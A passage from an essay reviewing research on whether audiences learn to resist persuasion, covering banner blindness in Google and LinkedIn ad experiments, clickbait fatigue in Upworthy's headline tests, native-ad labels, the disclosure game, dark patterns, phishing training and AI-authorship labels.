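Gwern quotes further details from the conference paper in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*. Google introduced one of the cuts over ten weeks, adding a tenth of its traffic each week. Each group's click rate jumped as soon as the cut took effect and then kept climbing. Even once all the groups saw the reduced load, those that had switched earlier had higher click rates than those that had switched later, and this difference is the effect of learning.

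The paper also splits search revenue into a product of six quantities:

Revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

Google's experiments detected no learned change in the number of users or in tasks per user. A task is something a person wants to get done, such as finding a hotel, and may take several searches. People who had tired of the ads kept using the search engine but clicked on fewer ads.

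Gwern doubts that better click rates alone could have made up for the revenue lost by cutting ads. The graph of the launch shows click rates rising by at most 20 per cent, and half as many ads at 1.2 times the click rate would yield only 60 per cent of the clicks. Gwern concludes that people must also have searched more. But the graph covers only one of the several launches that together halved the number of ads, and advertisers competing for fewer places may have paid more per click. Users did learn, but it is unclear how much of the lost revenue their learning made up.

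### The same experiment at LinkedIn

LinkedIn used Google's experimental design to study the ads in its mobile feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads from three items to nine. The usual gap was six. About a million members saw each test gap throughout the experiment. A separate pool of about 50 million saw a test gap on only 0.42 per cent of occasions and the usual gap the rest of the time, which showed how people reacted to a test gap they weren't used to.

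After three months, members with crowded feeds clicked on a smaller share of ads than people who saw equally crowded feeds only occasionally. Members with sparse feeds clicked on a larger share. So some LinkedIn members became blind to ads and others became more attentive to them, as Google's users had. Yan and colleagues say they held ad quality constant, which would mean that quantity alone can cause blindness. However, a feed with twice as many ads probably has to include some that suit the reader less well.

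The learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and most of it was still growing when the three months ended. Daily LinkedIn users settled into their new behaviour quickly, while infrequent visitors took longer but eventually caught up. Infrequent visitors see fewer ads in a month, so learning may depend more on the number of ads seen than on the number of days. If so, Google's single learning rate averages fast and slow learners together.

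### Tuning out without leaving

Other large experiments seem to show that people hardly react to advertising. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users almost free of ads, assigning them when they join, so they have never had ads in their news feeds. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to measure how much the ads bother everyone else. In 2022 they offered 53,083 people in 13 countries a random sum between 5 and 100 dollars to give up Facebook for a month, and paid a small random share of those who accepted. From the answers they estimated the sum at which half of users would agree.

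That sum was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $3.18. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) also report that people with ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook. They consider this weak evidence that ads annoy people, since an ad that works takes people to another site.

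In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid ads from people who were used to seeing them. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who agreed to install a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid most ads, cutting the share of ads in what they saw by 82 per cent. Their time on Facebook rose by only 6 per cent over six weeks, and in the main analysis even that increase could have been due to chance. Hiding ads for nineteen weeks made little further difference.

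Neither result conflicts with Google's, because people can ignore a site's ads and still value and use the site. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much people value Facebook, and the hiding experiment measured how much they use it. Google and LinkedIn measured whether people respond to the ads. Banner blindness may help explain why Facebook's ads bother people so little, since an ad takes almost no time or attention once someone has learned to skip it. The Facebook studies can't test this, because people who see no ads can't show whether they would ignore them.

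Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues came closer to studying learning with another group, for whom the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks on ads fell sharply. Time on Facebook showed no clear change in the first six weeks but was down 13 per cent over the full nineteen. The researchers suggest that people gradually revised their opinion of the site as they saw more irrelevant ads. The experiment had no later period in which everyone saw the same ads again, so we can't tell how much of the fall in clicks came from learning rather than from the poorly matched ads.

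Some people leave when they can't ignore ads. For 21 months, the music streaming service Pandora varied the number of audio ads its listeners heard. In the results that Gwern quotes, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2 per cent, and roughly two-fifths of that fall came from people who stopped using Pandora altogether. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Listeners can't look away from a sound, which may be why they reacted by listening less.

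### Why Google cut its ads

Google's users would have learned to ignore ads even if no one had measured it, but their learning changed what Google did because the company found a way to measure it and estimate its cost. In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, so that the ranking took account of how an ad would affect people's later behaviour. Before that, according to the conference paper, Google had no method for measuring long-term effects and relied on short-term signs of satisfaction.

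A company that ran only two-week tests would add the extra ads in the table, and two months later its revenue would be falling. It might well blame the economy and add more ads, since every new two-week test would favour them. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about Google's work, describes how adding ads brings in more money at first while the average ad gets worse and people look at ads less. Audience learning would make each ad less effective, and such a company would respond by showing more ads.

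Google also had a reason to act on what it found, because it owns the search page and loses money when people stop looking at ads there. An advertiser who tricks someone into a click keeps the whole benefit, while the resulting distrust hurts every advertiser on the page. PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift from CPC* describes newer Google research on an auction that would weigh each ad's predicted effect on future clicks alongside the advertiser's bid. No owner can do this for the whole web. If people learn from one site's bad banners to ignore banners everywhere, most of the damage falls on other sites, where the first site's experiments won't detect it.

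Even a company that measures clicks over the long run learns only which ads people keep clicking, not whether those ads are honest. It could keep its clicks up with better ads, or with ads that look like articles. In Google's case, quality meant a relevant ad that led to a good page, and users could judge both within seconds. But they can't tell that quickly whether a vitamin pill works, so a seller with a pleasant website and a false claim about memory loss might satisfy his customers for years.

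## Clickbait fatigue: whether headline tactics wear out

Headlines give readers much the same feedback as search ads do. Someone who clicks on "What this nurse found will amaze you" learns within seconds whether it does. If people learn to resist any tactic through repeated exposure, they should learn to resist clickbait, and many editors believe they have. The evidence is weaker than for banner blindness, because nobody seems to have run an experiment like Google's on headlines.

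### The curiosity gap

Clickbait is a headline that gets people to click by leaving out something important or by exaggerating. Its best-known form is the curiosity gap, a headline that makes readers aware of something they don't know and offers the story as the only way to find out. CSMaP's *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?* (2020), a research summary from New York University, quotes an Upworthy headline about a boy who makes anti-Muslim comments in front of an American soldier, which ends "The soldier's reply: priceless." Writers also use forward references, such as "this" or "what happened next", which point to something that only the story reveals. Other headlines ask a question, such as "How 'Kooky' is Trump's Keystone Pipeline Proposal?", an example from Engaging News Project's *Clickbait headlines*.

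*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) draws on curiosity research to explain that people are most curious when they know something about a subject but not everything. In one trivia experiment, curiosity peaked when people were about half sure of the answer. A reader who can guess what a headline leaves out has little reason to click, and neither does a reader who can't tell what the story is about.

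*How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes clickbait as a style from clickbait as any text optimized for clicks. A plain headline can win a headline test. If readers tired of the coy style, an editor who followed the tests would switch to plain headlines and keep optimizing.

### What fatigue would look like

The fatigue claim is that readers respond less to a headline device as they gain experience of it. To show this, researchers have to find that the device's advantage over a plain headline for the same story shrinks. A falling click rate isn't enough, because readers may be tired of the site, the subject or the news in general.

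| | Plain headline | Coy headline | Advantage of the coy headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Third year, if readers tire of the device | 1.0% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Third year, if readers tire of the site | 0.6% | 0.9% | 50% |

*Invented click rates.*

A proper test would compare one headline tactic against plain wording for several years, on the same platform and with the same readers. It would also need newcomers who had rarely seen the tactic. If the tactic's advantage over plain wording shrank for the regular readers but not for the newcomers, experience would be the likely reason. If it shrank for both, the tactic might have gone out of fashion, or the newcomers might have seen it elsewhere.

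No published study comes close to measuring how readers respond to randomly assigned headlines on one platform over many years. The archive of Upworthy's headline tests has random assignment and a single platform, but it covers little more than two years. Studies of sharing cover many publishers at one moment, and the longest study of headlines measures what publishers wrote, not how readers responded.

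### Two years at Upworthy

The closest evidence to a time trend comes from a control variable in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 Upworthy tests to find out whether negative words attract clicks, and controlled for the site's age when each story appeared. Later stories had clearly lower click rates (a coefficient of −0.309 on the log-odds scale). If they scaled age in standard deviations, as they did the share of negative words, the odds of a click fell by about 27 per cent for each standard deviation. They infer that Upworthy's headlines worked best while its editorial practices were new to people.

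Fatigue would produce such a fall, but so would several other things. The figure covers Upworthy's headlines as a whole and includes no plain headlines for comparison, so it can't distinguish between the second and third rows of the table. The readers also changed. Upworthy ran its tests in a sidebar on its own article pages, so everyone in them had already come to the site. Early visitors may have been enthusiasts, and the millions who followed may have been less keen from the start, in which case the average click rate would fall even if no individual's response changed.

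The effect of negative headlines depends greatly on the audience. Robertson and colleagues found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised Upworthy's click rate by 2.3 per cent. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, which draws on more than 150,000 headline experiments, found no average effect of negative wording across 398 news platforms, but large differences between them. The follow-up experiments suggest that the contrast with Upworthy may reflect what readers want from news rather than negativity wearing out over time. People looking for credible information took negative wording as a sign of manipulation and clicked less, while people looking for enjoyment could find it appealing. If a site gained more readers of the first kind, its negative headlines would become less effective even if no reader had learned to resist them.

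In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) come closer to following particular kinds of headline. They tested whether a result from one month predicts the result in another. Upworthy never reused a headline, so they sorted the headlines into 50 clusters of similar meaning and compared the clusters within two pairs through 2014. One cluster's advantage over the other varied from month to month. Click rates for similar headlines typically changed by about 15 per cent from one month to the next, which would easily hide a slow decline. The clusters also don't reliably identify headline tactics, because headlines with similar meanings may share a subject but not a tactic.

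Parikh and colleagues left out tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, when a caching fault interfered with the random assignment. The archive's curators reported the fault in 2024, after Robertson and colleagues had published. The fault matters more for the comparisons between headlines than for the downward trend, which never depended on random assignment.

### When a headline says too little

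Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used the same archive to ask how much a headline should give away. They scored each headline from 0 to 5 for concreteness, which is roughly how easily a reader can picture what the words refer to. To get each score, they averaged existing ratings of individual words ("tomato" gets 5, "idea" 1.62) and gave the names of people, places and organizations the top rating. The scores agreed fairly well with the ratings 176 people gave a sample of the headlines (a correlation of 0.61).

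They then compared headlines for the same story with the same picture in 8,977 tests. When all the headlines in a test were very vague, the more concrete ones did better, with a predicted click rate of 0.91 per cent against 0.86 per cent for the vaguer ones. When all of them were very concrete, the vaguer ones did better, with a predicted rate of 1.17 per cent against 1.06 per cent. Making a headline more concrete would have reduced clicks in about half the tests and increased them in about 9 per cent.

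So readers of Upworthy, a site famous for coy headlines, still favored vague ones, at least over the period as a whole. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias caution that these readers may have had an unusual taste for vagueness. Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of how much a headline withholds. One of Upworthy's early successes was a video it retitled "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". "Baby" is a very concrete word, but the headline doesn't reveal the point of the video.

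The result suggests another reason a tactic can appear to wear out. Suppose an editor finds that leaving one detail out of a headline raises clicks, so she leaves out a second, then a third. Eventually clicks fall because readers can no longer tell what the story is about. A first-time visitor would respond the same way. The editor may well conclude that readers have tired of the curiosity gap, when she has only left out too much.

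### Clickbait that raises no curiosity

Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, tested seven clickbait devices, including lists, questions and superlatives. In their first study, 149 people recruited online each saw eight headlines, one for each device and one that wasn't clickbait, with "read more" and "share" buttons under each. The non-clickbait headlines drew the most "read more" clicks, from 56 per cent of participants. Lists came next with 52 per cent, and headlines with words such as "must" or "could" came last with 37 per cent. The non-clickbait headlines did reliably better than four of the devices and about as well as the other three. They also scored highest for curiosity, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 for the devices.

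The stories differed from headline to headline, and some of the headlines meant to be plain were sensational. One announced that the Associated Press had revealed a "Secret Deal" with Iran and ended in an exclamation mark. The second study removed the difference in stories by using eight headlines written for a single article, and again clickbait aroused no more curiosity than the alternative.

In their third study, Molina and colleagues ran real headlines through four programs that detect clickbait. All four agreed on only 47 per cent of the headlines. Four coin tosses would all match about one time in eight, so the programs agreed more often than chance, but not enough to make "clickbait" a stable category. A researcher who used one detector on headlines from 2014 and another on headlines from 2020 could find a decline caused entirely by the change of software.

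These results might mean that clickbait once worked and people have since learned to ignore it, but the studies' methods changed along with their dates. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results on curiosity-gap headlines. The two clearly positive results come from papers published in 2002 and 2014, the three clearly negative ones come from 2019 and 2021, and the other four showed no clear effect. The 2014 result came from real clicks on real headlines, whereas the negative ones came from people who knew they were in a study. Nobody has repeated an old experiment with its original headlines to see whether the effect has disappeared.

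### Clicking and sharing

In a 2014 BuzzFeed essay, Ben Smith, then the editor of BuzzFeed News, wrote that "clickbait stopped working around 2009". He argued that a publisher can trick people into clicking, but that people who feel tricked won't share the story with their friends. But Upworthy didn't exist until 2012, and Smith himself complained of a virulent new strain of curiosity-gap headlines the winter before the essay.

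In *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022) ran a controlled experiment, then examined 19,386 articles from 27 publishers and found that clickbait articles had far fewer shares on Twitter. They explain this with the persuasion knowledge model, in which readers recognize the headline as a tactic, think less of the publisher and so share the story less. In an earlier version of the work, *The Antecedents and Rebroadcast Consequences of Clickbait*, Mukherjee, Dutta and Mani (2019) estimated the difference at about 69 retweets, when the average article had 145. They compared clickbait with other articles that had a similar publisher, topic and tone, and had paid online workers judge which headlines were clickbait. The workers classed 63 per cent of BuzzFeed's headlines as clickbait.

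Other studies of Twitter suggest instead that clickbait is shared more. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) looked at tweets in which a news outlet reworded its own headline. When the New York Times, the Economist or the Huffington Post turned a plain headline into a clickbait tweet, it tended to get more retweets, likes and replies. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* found that among 25,600 tweets, those with more sensational features had more retweets. The studies define clickbait differently, and in all of them researchers had to estimate how the same story would have done with another headline. The comparison of reworded tweets probably gives the best estimate because it isolates the wording more closely, but since the studies disagree, it is unclear whether clickbait reduces sharing at all.

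Sharing is a poor measure of whether a story disappointed people, because they forward 75 per cent of shared news links without opening them, according to *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a study of training people to detect clickbait. People who avoid sharing clickbait may have been let down by similar headlines in the past, which would be real audience learning, or they may just think that sharing a silly headline makes them look silly.

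*AI vs. Human-Authored Headlines* (2025) surveyed 624 Romanian students, and 54.5 per cent reported less trust in publications that often use clickbait. The students may have learned this distrust from experience, but they may also have given the answer that seemed respectable. The survey didn't track what they went on to click.

### Twenty years of headlines

Publishers have used clickbait tactics more over the past two decades, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, a summary of research by Pietro Nickl and colleagues. This suggests that readers still respond to these tactics, since publishers who count clicks should otherwise have dropped them. The researchers analysed about 40 million English-language headlines from that period, including those of the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC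 News Australia. Headlines grew longer and more negative, pronouns and question words became more common, and full sentences replaced phrases such as "Earthquake in Myanmar". On most of the measures, ordinary news headlines came to resemble Upworthy's.

Publishers may write this way because it still works. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) had freelance professionals write about scientific findings and gave some of them an incentive to attract attention. Those writers conveyed less information, though no more falsehoods, and their readers were more likely to ask to know more. The readers who asked ended up better informed. Most didn't ask, and they knew less and held more biased beliefs than they would have after reading the other writers' texts. Withholding information apparently still raises demand for it, but participants read only one item in an experiment,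 so the result may not hold for people who see such headlines all year.

Publishers may also be copying each other. Nickl describes the change as cultural selection, in which successful features become more common, sometimes without writers or readers noticing. Copying can keep a tactic in use after it has stopped helping anyone. A local newspaper without enough traffic to run its own tests may imitate the Guardian's headlines, assuming the Guardian has tested them. If every outlet uses coy headlines, they may win no extra readers overall, but the first outlet to return to plain ones could still lose clicks to its rivals.

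Alternatively, readers may tire of particular devices while publishers keep finding new ones. Nickl and colleagues counted broad features such as pronouns, which would stay common even if another device had replaced "you won't believe what happened next". Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* describes a possible successor, "rage bait", which uses mockery and insults to make people angry. Jieun Shin and colleagues sorted 568 Facebook headlines from 95 American outlets and found that rage bait attracted the most engagement, while headlines that withheld information did comparatively badly. According to BYU's *What is rage bait*, rage bait made up 18 per cent of the sample and headlines that withheld information 14 per cent.

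This fits the idea that anger has replaced curiosity as readers tired of the curiosity gap. But the sample comes from one period and leans towards controversial subjects such as Covid vaccines. Angry people also leave comments, which count as engagement, while curious people just click. Rage bait might have beaten the curiosity gap on this measure in 2013 too.

The last of the three explanations is the most favourable to fatigue, and the Max Planck data can't rule it out. But the data do count against the stronger claim that readers have learned to resist clickbait in general, because if the general style no longer attracted readers, publishers around the world would have spent years working against their own interests without noticing.

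### Readers or Facebook

The best-known evidence for fatigue is Upworthy's decline. At its peak the site reached up to 85 million people a month, according to CSMaP. By November 2014 it had 20 million visitors. Doctorow treats the fate of its headlines as an example of readers adapting. But *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) dates the collapse from November 2013, when Facebook changed the ranking that decides which posts its users see.

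A site's traffic from Facebook equals the number of times people see its headlines multiplied by the share of those views that lead to a click. Suppose Facebook shows the headlines 100 million times a month and 2 per cent of views lead to a click, giving the site 2 million visits. Traffic would fall to 1 million visits if readers tired of the headlines and the click rate halved, or if the click rate stayed the same and Facebook showed the headlines half as often. Traffic figures alone therefore can't show whether readers have tired of the headlines. Counts of retweets and likes in studies of sharing have the same weakness, since they also depend on how many people saw the post.

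The falling click rate in Upworthy's archive is better evidence of a change in readers than the lost traffic is. Facebook didn't control which headlines appeared in Upworthy's sidebar, so demotion couldn't lower those click rates directly, though it could have lowered them by changing who came to the site. Fatigue and demotion may well both have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

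Readers' disappointment also contributed to Facebook's demotion of clickbait. Mukherjee and colleagues quote the company's explanation that people clicked on such headlines and then "quickly return to News Feed", and that they had told the company they preferred clear headlines. But like an ad blocker, the new ranking could protect readers without making them any better at resisting clickbait.

YouTube tested a similar change in an experiment. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that the company lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style and kept a comparison group on the old ranking. People with the new ranking were watching 0.5 per cent less after three weeks, but more than the comparison group after three months. The tabloid videos had attracted viewers in the short run but apparently made YouTube less worth returning to, much as poor ads made Google's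 users less willing to click. This is a kind of learning about the platform as a whole, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone became better at resisting tabloid-style videos.

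## Unseen tactics, and recognition that does not protect

Coy headlines are easy to learn about because the wording is visible and readers find out within seconds whether the story was worth a click. Other tactics leave people with much less evidence, as when a bank pays for an article that looks like news or a seller leaves out the worst fact about a product. Still others seem to work even though nearly everyone knows about them. The hopeful view of audiences depends on people recognizing a tactic and then responding to it less, and in these cases either step can fail.

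### Advertisements that look like articles

Native advertising is paid content that imitates its surroundings, such as a sponsored article on a news site. Often only a label distinguishes it from unpaid content, and most readers miss the label. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 17 of 242 people (7 per cent) identified a sponsored article as advertising. In the second, 17 per cent did, and eye tracking showed that 40 per cent of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, compared with 90 per cent when it was in the middle. Readers may be missing the labels because of banner blindness.

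Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, tested different labels on a representative sample of 800 American adults. Their article, about the popularity of banking by phone, was a real advertisement for Bank of America. They placed it in a page from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Only 9 per cent of the people who saw it with a label recognized it as advertising. The figure was 3 per cent with "partner content", 10 per cent with "sponsored content", and 12 per cent with the plainest label, "paid advertisement from" and the bank's name.

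These figures may be somewhat too low. The researchers asked whether the page contained any advertising and, if so, where. A reader who took "advertising" to mean banners could have answered no while knowing that a bank had paid for the article.

Readers who recognized the advertisement rated the publisher as less credible than those who did not, at 3.9 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. This looks like the change of meaning that Friestad and Wright described. But the study did not randomly assign readers to notice the label, and those who noticed it were younger and better educated on average, so they may already have been more critical.

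Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, found little sign that native ads trick people. Their experiment with Zomato, a restaurant-search app that includes paid listings in its results, covered 265,975 users over about six weeks in 2014. Some users saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, some saw ads with an ordinary label ("Ad" or "Sponsored"), and others saw the label with a bold yellow highlight. Sahni and Nair reasoned that users who see ordinary labels should behave like users who see no label if the labels leave them deceived, and like users who see the highlight if they understand the labels.

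Advertised restaurants received 67 per cent more calls from users who saw ads than from users who saw none. Users who saw ordinary labels made about as many calls as those who saw highlighted ones, and more than those who saw no label. The extra calls came almost entirely from people who saw the ad, kept searching and later reached the restaurant through its ordinary listing, which people who had clicked by mistake would not do.

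In the news experiments, researchers asked readers what they had noticed, whereas Sahni and Nair only observed what users did. The settings also differ, since a paid listing still shows someone looking for dinner a restaurant she might like, while someone reading about phone banking may mistake a bank's sales pitch for a journalist's judgment. Sahni and Nair caution that people may respond differently to sponsored articles on news sites. It is fairly clear that most readers fail to recognize such articles, but much less clear how much this changes what they do next.

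### Reading silence

An attentive reader can find a label, but when a seller doesn't mention a product's weak point, the audience has to work out what the omission means.

In one well-known economic theory, sellers shouldn't benefit from withholding information about their quality. Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each restaurant can either post its true score or leave its window blank. If diners assumed that a blank window meant an average score of 3, restaurants with a 4 or 5 would post theirs. Blank windows would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so restaurants with a 3 would post as well. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the 2s would post too. In the end, only restaurants with a 1 leave their windows blank, and diners correctly read a blank window as a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

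Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory on 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or stay silent, and then another player, the receiver, guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. In some sessions players kept the same role throughout, and in others they switched at random. One set of sessions gave players feedback after each round, including the true number.

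Senders reported more than 90 per cent of the 4s and 5s, about half of the 2s or slightly fewer, and 11 per cent of the 1s. When a sender stayed silent, the number was therefore usually low, but receivers guessed too high.

| | Rounds 1–15: true average | Rounds 1–15: average guess | Rounds 31–45: true average | Rounds 31–45: average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.81 | 2.33 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
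| No feedback, changing roles | 1.88 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 2.19 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

*Numbers that senders withheld, and receivers' guesses of them, from Jin and colleagues.*

A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3. Over all 45 rounds, receivers without feedback made about three-fifths of the correction they should have made. This partial suspicion let senders profit by hiding many of the 2s that, in theory, they should have revealed. Senders did this knowingly, since they predicted the receivers' guesses accurately.

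With feedback, the gap had nearly closed by the last 15 rounds. People seem to have needed to see their own mistakes repeatedly, because other kinds of help did much less. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers without feedback made mistakes about as large as with the original payoffs. Playing some rounds as the sender didn't fix the problem either. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some players how often senders had reported and withheld each number, but the guesses in the next five rounds did not detectably improve.

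Even then, feedback improved players' guesses more than their understanding. Those who had received it learned to guess low, but they thought that senders reported 32 per cent of the 2s, when the true figure was 50 per cent. Not quite knowing why they should guess low may limit how well players can apply the lesson elsewhere. Jin and colleagues mention an experiment by Li and Schipper in which players had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another.

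The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research on films that studios withhold from critics until release. These films tend to be worse, and audiences don't fully allow for that. Cinema-goers find out how good the film is the same evening, but someone who buys a salad dressing with no fat content on the label can't tell how much fat it contains by tasting it.

The game also made the receivers' task easier, because they always knew that the sender had a number and had chosen to withhold it. A reader of a persuasive article about a tax usually doesn't know that the writer left out an inconvenient study, so there is no visible gap to make her suspicious.

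### What a label changes

Sponsorship labels can point out a tactic that people don't recognize unaided. Eisend and colleagues pooled experiments on these labels, covering 61 papers and 57 data sets, and found that the labels raised both recognition and resistance. The table below gives the average effects as correlations, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship. As a rough illustration, it also shows how many of 100 people with a label, and of 100 without one, would score in the upper half of the combined group.

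| Outcome | Correlation with seeing a label | Upper half, with label | Upper half, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.26 | 63 | 37 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 | 63 | 37 |
| Resistance | 0.11 | 56 | 44 |
| Credibility | −0.13 | 43 | 57 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 | 45 | 55 |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.02 | 49 | 51 |

*Correlations from Eisend and colleagues. The last is too small to distinguish from zero.*

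The effects of labels get smaller as the outcomes move from noticing an advertisement towards acting differently. The studies measured "resistance" mainly as scepticism, feelings of deception and critical thinking, and someone can experience all of these and still buy the product. Intention was the outcome closest to behaviour, and labels barely changed it.

Eisend and colleagues also distinguish between recognizing an advertisement and understanding its purpose. In their statistical model, people who recognized the content as advertising remembered the brand better, but recognition alone did not lower their opinion of it. Their opinion fell when they understood that someone was trying to persuade them. A label that only identifies an advertisement could therefore help the advertiser slightly.

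Sponsorship labels harmed brands less in later studies than in earlier ones, while their effect on persuasion knowledge stayed about the same. Perhaps people have grown used to being told that content is sponsored and mind it less. The later experiments may also have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that recognizing persuasion can come to have less effect on how people judge a brand.

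Labels appear to have even less effect in research on influencers, who recommend products to their followers on social media. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 251 papers and found that disclosing sponsorship had no significant effect on followers' attitudes, engagement or intention to buy. Many followers presumably knew about the payment already, and a label can't change the minds of those who have taken it into account or don't care about it.

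### Knowing and being influenced anyway

People also recognize some manipulation without a label. Dark patterns are interface designs, such as a pre-ticked box that signs a shopper up for a subscription, that steer users into choices they wouldn't make if fully informed and able to choose otherwise. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 people in the United Kingdom about dark patterns. Participants looked briefly at ten screens, nine of which contained dark patterns, and described anything that might influence them. They then read an explanation of each design and rated how likely it was to influence them.

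Participants generally knew that websites could manipulate them and often recognized manipulative designs, but Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues conclude that this awareness did not enable them to resist. In *All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey, people's general awareness was unrelated to how likely they thought they were to be influenced, but those who spotted more dark patterns rated their own risk lower. The survey didn't measure how anyone behaved on a real website, so we can't tell whether these people were safer or only felt safer.

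Many dark patterns work even on users who recognize them. If accepting cookies takes one click and refusing them takes six, a user who understands what the company is doing still has to make the six clicks. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) accepts that awareness isn't enough and proposes tools that let people change the interface themselves. Such tools would protect users the way an ad blocker does.

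A false warning that only two rooms are left is easier to resist, because it hurries only people who believe it. Consumers have seen so many of these messages on travel sites that they now ignore them on other kinds of site too, according to a report by Shaw cited by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues. They are applying what they learned from one group of sellers to another, which presumably also hurts sellers whose warnings are true.

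People may also fail to use what they know because they think persuasion works mainly on others. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements that rely on a genuine authority from those that rely on a false one. The lesson made the false authorities less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive. It worked best when the researchers first showed students that they had just fallen for a false authority. Telling students that they were vulnerable was less effective.

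Employers use a similar method against phishing emails, which criminals send to trick people into giving away passwords. The employers send staff fake phishing emails and give anyone who clicks a short lesson on the spot. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized experiment on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, using ten fake campaigns over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails less often than untrained ones, but the difference was less than two percentage points. Most people spent very little time on the lessons.

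These employees learned far less from feedback than the players in the disclosure game did, though they got it just as promptly. The players repeated one unchanging task 45 times in a single sitting, while the employees got an occasional email during the working day, each with a different pretext. The difficulty was teaching them to recognize a tactic that looks different every time. Someone who recognizes a phishing email will presumably delete it, so the study provides little evidence about whether recognition protects people.

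Readers can believe a label that says an AI wrote a message and still find the message convincing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. On average the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points. About 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds.

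Readers who ignore the label may be making a sensible judgment, because an argument for paying student athletes is no worse for having been written by an AI. Nora discounted the clerk's compliment because she had learned that clerks praise good and bad jackets alike. Readers can't learn how often AI-written messages mislead from a label that identifies only the author.

### What an optimizer keeps

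Optimization can increase the share of persuasion that uses hidden or irresistible tactics, so audiences can't count on it staying small. An optimizer keeps tactics that still raise response and drops those that people have learned to resist. The remaining tactics will increasingly be ones that people don't recognize, or recognize but can't resist. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as doctors who prescribe antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria without meaning to.

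Suppose a company uses 100 equally effective tactics, 80 of them obvious and 20 hard to notice. Each year its customers learn to resist three-quarters of the obvious tactics still in use but only a tenth of the hidden ones, and the company drops the tactics that have stopped working. After one year, 20 obvious tactics and 18 hidden ones remain. After two years, 5 obvious tactics and about 16 hidden ones remain. Hidden tactics have grown from a fifth of the total to about three-quarters, although the company never set out to hide anything.

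The customers are still better off, since they face about 21 working tactics instead of 100. They lose that benefit only if the company finds replacements. But if a researcher asked them which tactics they had learned to resist, they would give a long and encouraging list, and the researcher would learn nothing about the tactics that still work.

Advertising offers some examples of this kind of selection. Sahni and Nair describe native ads as a response to doubts about banners, the spread of ad blockers and falling revenue from older formats. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence from Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising* that publishers made labels on sponsored material less prominent after advertisers complained that readers could recognize it too easily. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite research in which people noticed mild dark patterns less readily than aggressive ones. A company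 that dropped designs once users complained would therefore probably end up with the mild ones.

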